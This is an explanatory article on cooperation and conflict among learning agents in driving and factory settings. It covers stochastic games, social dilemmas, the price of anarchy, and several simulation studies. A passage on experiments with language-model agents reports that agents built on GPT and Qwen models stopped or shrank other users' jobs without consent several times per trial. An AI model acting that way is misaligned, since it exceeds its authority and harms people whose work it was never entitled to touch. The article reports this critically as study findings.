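# Mixed-motive cooperation among learning agents in driving and factories

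## Games in which learning agents' interests partly conflict

A mixed-motive game is one in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Road traffic is an example, and so is a factory in which several customers' jobs compete for the same machines. Here the players are learning agents, which are programs that improve their behaviour by trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several such agents in a shared environment. Agents trained this way may or may not reach one of the outcomes that game theory describes as stable among self-interested players.

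*Stochastic Market Games* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2022) names autonomous driving and factories as a service, which sell machine time to outside customers, as future applications in which agents may have conflicting goals. When two driverless cars from different companies approach the point where a slip road joins a motorway, there is room for one to go first and the other to follow. Each company would rather its own car went first, but neither gains from a crash or from both cars braking to a halt. Similarly, when two factory customers need the same machine at the same time, each would like the other to wait, but both benefit if the plant runs smoothly.

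Mixed-motive driving already occurs outside simulation. In San Francisco, Amazon's Zoox competes with Waymo for passengers, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026), so separately owned fleets share the same streets. In October 2026, pedestrians filmed a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab blocking one another, which Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls the first three-way showdown on film after earlier two-way ones. According to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news item based on the video, the cars met on a narrow street in Austin, and each ran its own company's software with no means of negotiating with the others. The video shows that such stand-offs happen, but not how often. The evidence for factories is weaker still, since most of it comes from small simulations.

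### The stochastic game

The usual model for both cases is the stochastic game, which many machine-learning researchers call a Markov game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule and one reward function per agent. At each step, all the agents choose an action at once. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent then receives its own reward.

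A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. Starting from state s, a given set of policies is worth this much to agent i:

V_i(s) = E[ r_i,0 + γ·r_i,1 + γ²·r_i,2 + … ]

Here r_i,t is agent i's reward at step t, E is the average over chance events, and γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now.

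At the merge, the state holds the cars' positions and speeds, the actions are to accelerate, brake or hold steady, and the transition rule is mostly physics. A car's reward might add up its progress and subtract a large penalty for a collision. In the factory, the state records which machines are busy and each job's progress, and the actions send a job to a machine or keep it waiting. In Smartfactory, the simulated plant that Schmid and colleagues built, an agent earns its reward only once its job has visited every machine on its list. Real agents rarely see the full state. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) therefore let each car act only on its own partial observations when they model driving as a Markov game in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*.

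With a single agent, the model reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker in a changing environment. The best policy is then the one that maximises that agent's value. With several agents, each has its own value to maximise, and that value depends on all the agents' policies.

How much trouble this causes depends on how the agents' rewards are related. At one extreme, all agents receive the same reward, as members of a team do. At the other, in a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero, so with two players one's gain is the other's loss. General-sum games place no restriction on the rewards, and mixed-motive games are the general-sum games between the two extremes. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) similarly defines them as games whose rewards are neither fully aligned nor strictly opposed. *Coopetition-Gym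 v1* (2026), which presents a set of test environments for such games, treats the relative weight of cooperation and competition as continuous, and notes that benchmarks have covered the middle of this range less systematically than either end.

Schmid and colleagues built a two-player game with an adjustable level of conflict. Each player picks one of two actions. With no conflict, both earn a reward if their actions match and neither does otherwise, so they only have to coordinate. As conflict increases, one player earns more for a mismatch, until each player can earn a reward only when the other gets none. The researchers trained two agents, each on its own reward, 25 times at every level of conflict. Under mild conflict, the pair's combined reward stayed close to the best achievable. It fell short once one player could earn more from a mismatch than the two together could earn from a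 match. Partial conflict therefore does not by itself prevent cooperation, at least in a game this small.

### Who owns the agents

Whether two merging cars have conflicting interests can depend on who owns them. A single operator can give every car in its fleet the same reward, such as the negative of the fleet's total delay, so that the cars have no conflict with each other. Separate owners have no reason to do this. Factories differ in the same way: some schedule their own orders, while others have customers who each send an agent to compete for machine time. Garrido-Merchán counts every system whose agents have separate owners as general-sum, and calls the choice of reward structure the most consequential line in the specification of an environment.

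With a common reward, a central controller can treat the combination of all agents' actions as one large action and solve an ordinary single-agent problem. A common reward helps less when agents choose separately. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with a game in which two agents share one payoff and each has three actions. They receive 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second, and 4 if both choose the third. A first paired with a second gives −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. If one agent is learning while its partner still picks at random, its expected payoff is −3.33 for the first action, −4.67 for the second and 1.33 for the third. Both agents drift to the safer third action and receive 4 instead of 10, even though their interests do not conflict.

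Recent evidence from a different kind of agent, built on language models, suggests that a group does worse when each user has a separate agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own. In one environment, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5 as the model, the single agent reached 64 per cent of the best achievable value. Separate agents reached 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they could not. The gap was narrower in an environment where programmers competed to get their code merged before a deadline, with the single agent reaching 92 per cent and separate agents 81 per cent.

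These agents follow written instructions and did not learn by trial and error in the shared environment, so the figures do not carry over to MARL. The coordinator also sees every user's request, while a separate agent starts with only its own user's, so some of the gap may come from information being split among the agents rather than from divided interests. Paliskara and colleagues closed the gap in a simulated clinic where each patient had an agent. When they told the agents to insist on same-day bookings and to act on what they heard from other callers, the success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3.

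### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, observes the rewards and shifts its policy towards actions that led to high rewards, without being shown which actions are correct. Rahmani and colleagues note that for a car, the reward typically covers progress towards the destination, lane keeping, collision avoidance and comfort, and that training takes millions of interactions, which is why nearly all of it happens in simulation.

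Q-learning is one of the two main families of methods. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new state s′, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of this error is added to the old estimate. Suppose a car estimates the value of braking at 2. It brakes, receives no immediate reward, and reaches a state whose best action it values at 4. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (0 + 3.6 − 2) = 2.16. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random to keep exploring.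 When there are too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without a table. The policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. The most common version in the driving work is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO computes the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities and removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1, to keep one lucky or unlucky batch of experience from changing the policy too much.

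Both families were designed for a single agent. The simplest way to use them with several agents is independent learning, in which each agent learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Agents don't need to know each other's goals, which according to Schmid and colleagues explains the method's popularity in mixed-motive work. Independent learning also suits agents with separate owners, who are unlikely to disclose their reward functions.

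Treating the other agents as part of the environment is exactly right when they all keep fixed policies. Garrido-Merchán shows that one can then average over their actions and fold them into the transition rule and the reward, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process. Its optimal policy is the agent's best response, meaning the policy that earns it the most against those particular partners.

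But the partners are learning too, so the condition fails whenever all agents train at once. As the others change, so do the rewards and transitions that one agent experiences, even though the road or factory stays the same. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. The three-action game above shows how large the change can be. The first action is worth −3.33 against a partner that chooses at random and 10 against a partner that has settled on the first action. An agent that rejected this action early, while its partner still chose at random, was therefore right at the time. The standard proof that Q-learning converges assumes a fixed environment, so it no longer applies.

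One partial remedy is to change policies slowly and in small steps, which gives each agent time to adapt to the others. PPO helps by limiting step size. Another, which Rahmani and colleagues describe as dominant in traffic work, gives each agent an evaluator during training that receives the full state and every agent's actions, then removes it afterwards. A company can do this in its own simulator, but not with a competitor's cars.

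In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) describe driving as a mixed-motive game and use this method in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They start from recorded traffic scenes with up to 32 road users, all controlled by one neural network. (Schmid and colleagues tested their simulated factory with at most 16 agents.) Each copy sees only its own surroundings and has its own destination. It earns +1 for getting there and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. All the copies' experience updates the same network weights, so the agent's partners improve as it does. The training covered 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving.

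In this set-up, the cars share network weights but not a reward. Each car collects only its own +1 or −1, so two copies of the same network can have conflicting interests at a junction. Because both copies follow the same policy, self-play is a poor model of an encounter between two companies' cars. Self-play can also settle on driving habits that people do not share, a problem discussed in later sections.

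### Equilibrium, efficiency and three small games

We need a few more terms to describe how well agents have cooperated, and the prisoner's dilemma is the usual example for defining them. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the table and the two after it, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
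| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have traditional names: the temptation T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R = 3 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for cooperating with a defector.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game, because defecting gives a player the higher payoff whatever the other does. Against a cooperator, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

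The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Garrido-Merchán shows that it contains every outcome in the table except the equilibrium. This includes the lopsided outcomes, in which one agent gets 5 and the other gets 0, so an outcome on the frontier can be grossly unfair. Total welfare is the sum of the payoffs, which is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 for either lopsided outcome and 2 for mutual defection. Because mutual defection is the equilibrium in this game, an engineer who asks only that the agents reach an equilibrium is asking for the outcome with the lowest total welfare.

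In other games the term "equilibrium" is even less specific, because a single game can have several equilibria with very different payoffs. Learning agents also don't reliably reach one. Garrido-Merchán gives a weaker general result based on each agent's regret, the amount by which its total reward falls short of what the best single fixed action would have earned. If every agent's average regret per round tends to zero, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no agent would have gained by committing in advance to one action. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do many other patterns.

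The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. The selfish outcome is wasteful but stable, because no agent gains by changing its action alone. Drivers who all take the route that is quickest for themselves can end up in this position, and so can factory jobs that all take a machine as soon as they can. The section on lasting cooperation covers whether repeating the game helps.

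The second game is the choice of a side of the road.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Choosing which side of the road to use is not strictly a mixed-motive game, because the players' payoffs match in every outcome. It belongs here because road users have to settle such matters alongside the ones they disagree about. Either side works, but problems arise when groups with different habits meet.

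The third is the give-way game. Each agent prefers to go first, but both lose if both go or both wait.

| | Go | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Go | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| Wait | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

This game is a simplified model of the merge, and it also fits two transport robots that meet in a factory aisle. It resembles the textbook game of chicken, but in Garrido-Merchán's version of chicken the players' combined payoff is highest when both hold back, whereas here both cars would then stay still and gain nothing. Rahmani and colleagues point out that many driving encounters have two equilibria, "I yield, you go" and the reverse, and that choosing between them requires something extra, such as a convention or a rule of precedence. Without it, the agents may crash or sit facing each other, as three robotaxis did in Austin. Even if they avoid both outcomes, the same agent may end up waiting every time.

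## Greedy learning over shared machines and materials

Social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma have an exact definition. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give four conditions on the payoffs T, R, P and S:

1. R > P: mutual cooperation pays each player more than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating with a defector.
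3. 2R > T + S: two cooperators earn more in total than a cooperator and a defector.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The fourth condition gives each player a reason to defect. If T > R, the reason is greed, because exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one. If P > S, the reason is fear, because a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. Both motives are present in the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, since 5 > 3 and 1 > 0. In chicken, the only motive is greed. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for less alone, and the only reason to defect is fear that the partner won't turn up.

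The give-way game is not a social dilemma under this definition. If waiting counts as cooperating, each player gets 0 when both cooperate, which is less than the 1 a player gets by waiting while the other goes.

### Why a learner drifts towards defection

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against a partner who cooperates with probability p. Cooperating earns the agent 3p per round on average. Defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is 1 + p more whatever the value of p.

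A Q-learner learns from its own rewards that defecting earns more. If it treats every round as the same state, the discounted future term in its update is the same for both actions, so only the immediate reward makes their estimated values differ. Early in training, both agents choose at random. Cooperating then earns 1.5 per round on average and defecting earns 3, so both agents start to defect more often. When each cooperates in only a tenth of rounds, cooperating earns 0.3 and defecting earns 1.4. Each agent's shift toward defection has lowered the other's reward, but defecting still earns more than cooperating, so both end up defecting and earn 1 each instead of the 3 each they would earn if both cooperated.

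The update contains no term for the partner's loss. When an agent switches to defection, it gains 2 and its partner loses 3 if the partner is cooperating, or it gains 1 and its partner loses 4 if the partner is defecting. A loss or gain that an agent causes to others but that its own reward leaves out is called an externality.

In work first presented in 2021, Schmid and colleagues had two independent Q-learners play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 1,000 runs of 4,000 rounds each. The average combined reward stayed low, and the learners usually converged on mutual defection. The researchers attribute this to a lack of reciprocity, which requires an agent to reason about how its behaviour affects the other's. This type of learning does not include such reasoning.

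In a later experiment, reported in the doctoral thesis *Dezentrale Marktmechanismen zur Förderung kooperativen Verhaltens in selbstinteressierten Multiagentensystemen*, Schmid (2023) trained pairs of Q-learners 100 times on each of three dilemmas. The pairs came closest to the best possible total in chicken, did worse in the stag hunt and worst in the prisoner's dilemma. The totals, which Schmid reads as a measure of cooperation, depend partly on the payoffs. In this version of chicken, a pair still earns 5 out of a possible 6 when one player exploits the other, while a pair of defectors in the stag hunt earns 2 out of 8.

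However, *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, two Q-learners can learn to cooperate even if both start by always defecting. They learn a strategy called Pavlov, in which a player repeats its last action if that action earned a high reward and switches otherwise. The agents must remember the previous round, so that defecting now leads to a different state from cooperating now and estimated future reward can favour cooperation. The proof assumes self-play, although experiments without that assumption still produced cooperation most of the time. A later section covers the conditions under which such cooperation lasts.

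### A game with adjustable conflict

In the two-player game from the previous section, Schmid and colleagues vary the level of conflict with a parameter α, which is unrelated to the learning rate. The following payoffs fit the published description and use the researchers' values of 0.375 for player 1's reward (R₁) and 2.625 for player 2's (R₂).

| | Both choose the same action | They choose different actions |
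|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 2.625 − α | α |
| Total | 3 − α | α |

As α rises, the best achievable total falls from 3 to 1.5 at α = 1.5, where the two totals are equal, and then climbs back to 3. This turning point is (R₁ + R₂)/2, as the chart in Schmid's thesis correctly shows. The paper by Schmid and colleagues misprints it once as 2/(R₁ + R₂), which is 0.67, and once as R₁ + R₂/2, which is 1.69.

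The thesis tested 20 values of α between 0 and 3 and averaged the last 500 of 4,000 rounds. The learners' combined reward began to fall short at α = 1.5. Above that, the gap widened and results varied more from run to run.

The payoffs may explain this. Once α exceeds 1.31, player 2 earns more from a mismatch while player 1 still earns more from a match, so one of them always wants to switch. In the only equilibrium, each player picks between the two actions at random with equal probability. Their combined reward then averages 1.5 for every α above 1.31, which at α = 3 is half of what they could earn. Player 1 could avoid this loss by sticking to one action and letting player 2 choose the other. At α = 3, player 1 would then earn about 0.19 less per round and player 2 about 1.69 more. But player 1 learns only from its own reward, so it keeps trying to match.

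At this level of conflict, the better outcome leaves player 1 slightly worse off and the other player much better off. The game is therefore not a social dilemma in the strict sense, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players lose by being selfish.

### From single choices to whole policies

A factory agent moves, waits and occupies machines over hundreds of steps, and only the overall pattern is considerate or greedy. Leibo and colleagues, then at DeepMind, adapted the theory to such cases by applying the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies rather than single actions. They call a stochastic game a sequential social dilemma if it has a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies whose long-run payoffs meet the four conditions above. Behaviour can be more or less cooperative, so the researcher has to choose a measure, such as how often an agent attacks,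 and set thresholds on it.

In their first example, Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each apple is worth 1. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Firing earns nothing directly, but removing the rival leaves the shooter alone with the apples. The researchers trained two independent learners for 40 million steps in each of many versions of the game. The learners fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. To find the payoffs, they paired peaceful policies with aggressive ones and recorded what each earned. When the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

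Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, because removing a rival brings a benefit only later. Giving future rewards more weight therefore doesn't always help independent learners cooperate.

In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are nearby at the capture. Like Gathering, it can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Aiming at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone.

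A factory may resemble Wolfpack. An agent can head straight for the next machine with little attention to other agents, but to stand aside at the right moment it must recognise that another agent's job matters more. Greedy behaviour would then be easier to learn as well as better rewarded.

Later researchers have built collections of such games. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) use Schelling diagrams to check that each game in their collection is a dilemma. These diagrams plot what a cooperator and a defector each earn against the number of other players who cooperate.

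### Two simulated factories

Schmid and colleagues built two factory environments to study this kind of conflict with more than two agents. In Smartfactory, agents move around a grid to visit the machines on their lists. They get a reward only for finishing a job, 5 for a high-priority job and 1 for a low-priority one. After one agent uses a machine, no agent can use it for eight steps. According to Schmid's thesis, episodes are too short for the agents to finish every job, so the order in which they use the machines affects the total reward.

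Suppose an agent with a high-priority job and an agent with a low-priority job need the same machine, and only the one that gets it will finish in time. If the low-priority agent takes it, that agent gains 1 and the other misses out on 5, so the pair earns 1 instead of 5.

Whether standing aside is ever in an agent's interest depends on who holds the high-priority jobs. Assume that each agent has the high-priority job half the time and reaches the machine first half the time. Each can follow one of two policies, which are to give way when its own job is the less important one, or always to take the machine if it gets there first. The average payoff per encounter is then:

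| Agent's own policy | Other agent gives way | Other agent never gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Give way | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Never give way | 2.75 | 1.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agent gets 0.25 more by never giving way, whichever policy the other follows, but two agents that never give way get 1.5 each instead of 2.5. If one agent always had the low-priority jobs, it would lose by giving way, however much it valued future rewards.

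The other environment, Refinery, has permanently unequal roles. A refining agent can consume a unit of raw material for a reward of 0.02 or refine it for no reward. Only a consuming agent can use refined material, and it earns 5 per unit. A refiner that maximises its own reward therefore consumes the raw material, and the group gets 0.02 from a unit that could have yielded 5, a loss of 99.6 per cent.

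Schmid and colleagues also call this a dilemma, but selfish play doesn't leave both agents worse off, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. The refiner loses 0.02 for each unit it refines, and the consumer can't repay it under the rules. Refining and not refining are both on the Pareto frontier, even though total reward is much higher with refining. Any payment between 0.02 and 5 per unit would leave both agents better off, which is the idea behind the markets in a later section.

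The researchers trained groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents in both environments. Without an added mechanism, independent deep Q-learners (Q-learning with a neural network) and independent PPO learners earned no more than the researchers expected from self-interested play. In the thesis, which averages 30 training runs, their combined reward stayed in the lower or middle part of the range between the worst and best results. The published results are mostly learning curves, so there is no exact figure for the waste.

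Much of the shortfall in reward comes from the agents' incentives rather than from a failure to learn their jobs. Deep Q-learners with the same settings came close to the best total in Smartfactory once they could trade rewards, so they were evidently capable of working the machines.

The evidence is weaker for a third method, Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (MADDPG), which uses the training-time evaluators described earlier. It did worst of all in the thesis, and its combined reward fell during training. Extra information is unlikely to make the agents less greedy, since each still maximises its own reward. However, Schmid chose MADDPG's settings by hand in a scenario with at most two agents, so poor tuning may explain much of the result.

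### Which factories have separate owners

Both simulations assume that each agent cares only about its own job. Schmid's thesis justifies this with the example of robots from different firms that share a plant to save money, as they might in a factory as a service.

Factories often serve separate customers, but they can do so without giving those customers control of the machines. A chip foundry makes chips for competing companies, but the foundry decides which batch goes through which machine, so one scheduler can weigh the customers' interests against each other. The simulations describe a plant only if customers also send their own agents to claim machines, or if an engineer rewards each agent only for its own jobs. In a single-owner plant, the engineer can fix the reward problem by changing the rewards.

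Some manufacturing research starts from that position. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a design for smart factories, focuses on the cooperative setting, in which all the agents work towards a joint objective. An owner can remove the conflict of interest between machines by giving them all the same reward, but then an agent can't tell from that reward whose action earned it. The paper lists this problem, called credit assignment, as one of the main difficulties.

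Agents in different factories are more likely to have separate owners than agents in the same factory. *Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives* (Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville, 2024) simulates three factories that buy parts from two suppliers. The cheaper supplier charges 2 per part and can make 100 a day, while the other charges 5 and can make 450. Half of each factory's reward comes from its own profit. The other half is a bonus that all three receive if at least 80 per cent of orders across the supply chain go out on time.

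If every factory uses the cheap supplier, parts arrive late and everyone risks losing the bonus. Under the published reward formula, moving 60 parts to the expensive supplier lowers a factory's score by 0.3, while the bonus adds 0.5 to the score of each factory. A factory gains by moving its order if that alone secures the bonus, but it would gain more if another factory moved instead. If two factories must move to secure the bonus, a factory that moves alone loses 0.3.

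Over ten training runs, the factories bought mostly from the cheap supplier and averaged a score of 0.505. With a manager agent that paid them to change suppliers, they averaged 0.617, excluding the payments, so selfish buying scored well below what the same supply chain could achieve. Akatsuka's team is partly based at Hitachi, an industrial company, but this too is a small simulation. Crowding around one supplier is a form of congestion, the subject of the next section.

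### Separate agents with written instructions

Of the language-model experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, the programmers' queue is the most similar to Smartfactory. Four users' software fixes have to pass through one or two shared test machines, and there isn't time for them all. The separate agents did worse than the single agent largely because they merged fixes in the wrong order. They merged the more valuable fix first in only 19 to 49 per cent of pairs of merged fixes, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for the single agent.

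Some of the other failures look more like inaction than greed. In the shared computing budget, many agents never did anything. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole drop.

Other agents were too forceful. Those built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per trial, while those built on Claude Opus 5 never did. Trials with this interference usually produced more total value than trials of the same scenario without it. Stopping someone else's unimportant job can free resources for an important one, so a high total does not show that the agents treated every user acceptably.

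In the programmers' queue, a shared ranking solved most of the problem. When the researchers told the Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of priority, the team did about as well as a team with an added leader, which achieved 97 per cent of the best possible value. Sonnet 5 agents also needed to be told to drop the last fix. These agents accepted a ranking that put some of their own users last. A Smartfactory learner that could see the same ranking would still lose its reward of 1 by standing aside, and training on that reward alone would teach it to take the machine.

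## Self-interested choice of routes and machines

Factories that all order from the cheapest supplier delay one another's parts, just as drivers who all take the quickest road slow one another down. Congestion is an externality because a driver who joins a queue considers their own wait but not the extra wait they cause others.

The price of anarchy measures how much selfish choice can worsen the outcome. It is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest cost a planner could achieve, so a value of 1 means that selfish choice wastes nothing. The analyst has to choose the measure of cost, which is usually the average travel time for roads and often the time at which the last job finishes for a factory.

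### Two roads

Suppose many drivers travel from a suburb to a city centre. A wide road always takes 1 hour. A narrow but more direct road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everyone takes it, and everyone's journey lasts an hour.

If a planner sends a share x down the narrow road, the average journey in hours is:

(1 − x)·1 + x·x

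This is lowest at x = 1/2. Half the drivers then take 60 minutes and the other half take 30, which averages 45. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

Nobody's journey is longer under the even split than at the equilibrium, but the even split is unstable because anyone on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching.

A toll can maintain the split. Drivers on the narrow road spend x² hours on it in total, which grows at a rate of 2x as more drivers join. Half of this increase is the new driver's own journey time, and the other half is the delay to everyone else. If each driver on the narrow road pays a toll worth x hours, the journey and toll together are worth 2x hours, which equals the wide road's 1 hour when x = 1/2. The toll is then worth 30 minutes, so drivers on the narrow road are no better off than before unless they get some of the revenue back.

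*Coordination mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati, 2004) cites a proof that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio for any network in which travel times rise linearly with traffic. If times can rise more steeply, the ratio has no upper limit. For example, if the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, selfish drivers still take an hour, but a planner could cut the average to about 17 minutes.

### Two machines

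Suppose four agents have one job each, with lengths 2, 2, 1 and 1, and each agent picks one of two identical machines. Each machine releases all its jobs together when the last is done, so each agent does better on the machine with less total work.

If both long jobs are on one machine and both short jobs on the other, the machines finish at 4 and 2. Moving a long job would bring the other machine's total to 4, so its owner would gain nothing. Moving a short job would make it finish later. This assignment is therefore an equilibrium, and the factory finishes at 4. With one long and one short job on each machine, it would finish at 3, so the ratio is again 4/3.

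The better arrangement is also an equilibrium, because any job that moved would finish later. Unlike the selfish drivers, whose only equilibrium was wasteful, these agents have a good equilibrium available but can get stuck in a bad one.

They can also do badly by choosing at random. If two jobs of length 1 each choose between two machines at random, they land on the same one half the time, and the average finishing time is 1.5 instead of 1.

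Christodoulou and colleagues proposed improving such outcomes with a coordination mechanism. In a factory, this is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets the order in which each machine processes its jobs. The rule can depend only on the jobs at that machine. If it could depend on all the jobs in the factory, a central scheduler could simply assign them.

Under the best rule they found, each machine runs its longest job first and releases each job as soon as it is done. Each machine also adds a tiny delay, chosen so that no agent is indifferent between two machines. In the example above, the second long job on a machine would finish at 4. Its owner now does better by moving it to the other machine, where it runs before the short jobs and finishes at 2. The long jobs therefore end up on different machines, each short job runs after one of them, and the factory finishes at 3.

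With m machines, this rule guarantees a price of anarchy of at most 4/3 − 1/(3m), which is 7/6 for two machines. Jobs of length 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 reach that limit on two machines. Under the rule, the last job finishes at time 7, while a planner would put the two longest jobs on one machine and the rest on the other, finishing at time 6.

Christodoulou and colleagues compare payments, which a later section covers, to tolls, and their own mechanisms to traffic lights. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* applies the idea to roads by deliberately slowing some of them, and improves on the 4/3 ratio for networks like the two-road example. In that example, a signal could raise the narrow road's travel time above an hour whenever more than half the drivers used it. Drivers would then stay evenly split between the two roads, so the signal would not have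 to delay anyone.

Correa and Queyranne (2012), in *Efficiency of Equilibria in Restricted Uniform Machine Scheduling*, describe a large Chilean wine producer that faced a version of the machine problem. Its product managers each chose a bottling line more or less independently, and the company was considering whether to centralise these decisions. Correa and Queyranne modelled the cost of each batch as its waiting time multiplied by its value, and assumed that every line first bottles the wine with the most value per unit of work. They proved that the price of anarchy is exactly 4, so centralising could cut the total cost by at most three-quarters. That is the worst case, and this company might save less because its managers may already have been choosing well.

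If the lines order equally ranked batches differently, there may be no equilibrium in which every batch stays on one line. In an example that Correa and Queyranne adapted from earlier work, one batch moves to a second line to finish sooner. This leads two other batches to change lines, and one of them goes ahead of the first batch. The first batch can then finish sooner by going back, and the cycle starts again.

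### Learning routes at the same time

When cars learn their own routes, the remedy for a bad result depends on its cause. A toll or an ordering rule may help if the cars settle into a bad equilibrium, but cars that never settle need a better way to learn. The learning cars may also do well themselves while making journeys longer for people who are not learning, and an average over all drivers can hide this harm.

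Selfish drivers are certain to settle on routes if the time a road takes depends only on how many drivers use it and drivers change routes one at a time. The journal version of *Coordination Mechanisms*, by Christodoulou and colleagues, uses a quantity called the potential, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced. To calculate it, one adds up the time each road would take with one user, with two users, and so on up to its current number, and then adds together the totals for all the roads. Whenever a driver switches to a faster route, the potential falls by exactly the time that driver saves. It can't fall forever, so the switching must stop, and it stops at an equilibrium.

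The argument fails when many drivers switch at once. If ten drivers notice that a road was empty yesterday, they may all take it today and jam it.

*RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) is a simulation framework for studying this problem. Each simulated day, every driver picks a route, and the traffic simulator SUMO calculates how long each journey takes. Some drivers follow a standard model of how people choose routes, and the others are cars that learn by MARL.

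In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (February 2025), Psarou, Akman and colleagues simulated 22 commuters choosing between two routes. Drivers on the shorter route must give way where it meets the longer one. There are two equilibria. In one, everyone takes the shorter route and the average journey lasts 53.1 seconds. In the other, everyone takes the longer route and the average is 65.9 seconds.

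The researchers first replaced one human driver with a learning car, which quickly found the best route with every algorithm they tried. They then had ten cars learn at once for about 8,000 simulated days, or nearly 22 years, while the 12 human drivers kept to their usual route. Starting from the better equilibrium, the average journeys after training were:

| | All 22 drivers (seconds) | The 12 human drivers (seconds) |
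|---|---|---|
| Before the cars learned | 53.1 | not reported separately |
| Multi-agent PPO | 54.0 | 51.2 |
| Independent PPO | 57.4 | 55.9 |
| Independent Q-learning | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Four other algorithms | 67.0 to 71.8 | 66.2 to 71.5 |

Only the two PPO methods came close to the best outcome. With the other five, the cars kept switching between the routes, and the average journey was longer than if they had settled at either equilibrium. In smaller fleets, some algorithms began to fail with only four learning cars.

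Sometimes the cars lost time and the human drivers did not. When everyone started on the longer route, cars trained with independent Q-learning had journeys of 80.0 seconds, compared with 69.9 for cars trained with PPO. The human drivers' journeys were slightly shorter with the Q-learning cars, at 61.1 seconds, than with the PPO cars, at 62.5.

In another version, the human drivers could also change routes, with a 10 per cent chance of switching. The PPO cars still settled, but at the worse equilibrium, on the longer route, even though everyone had started on the shorter one. The average journey rose to 70.1 seconds with independent PPO and 72.3 seconds with multi-agent PPO.

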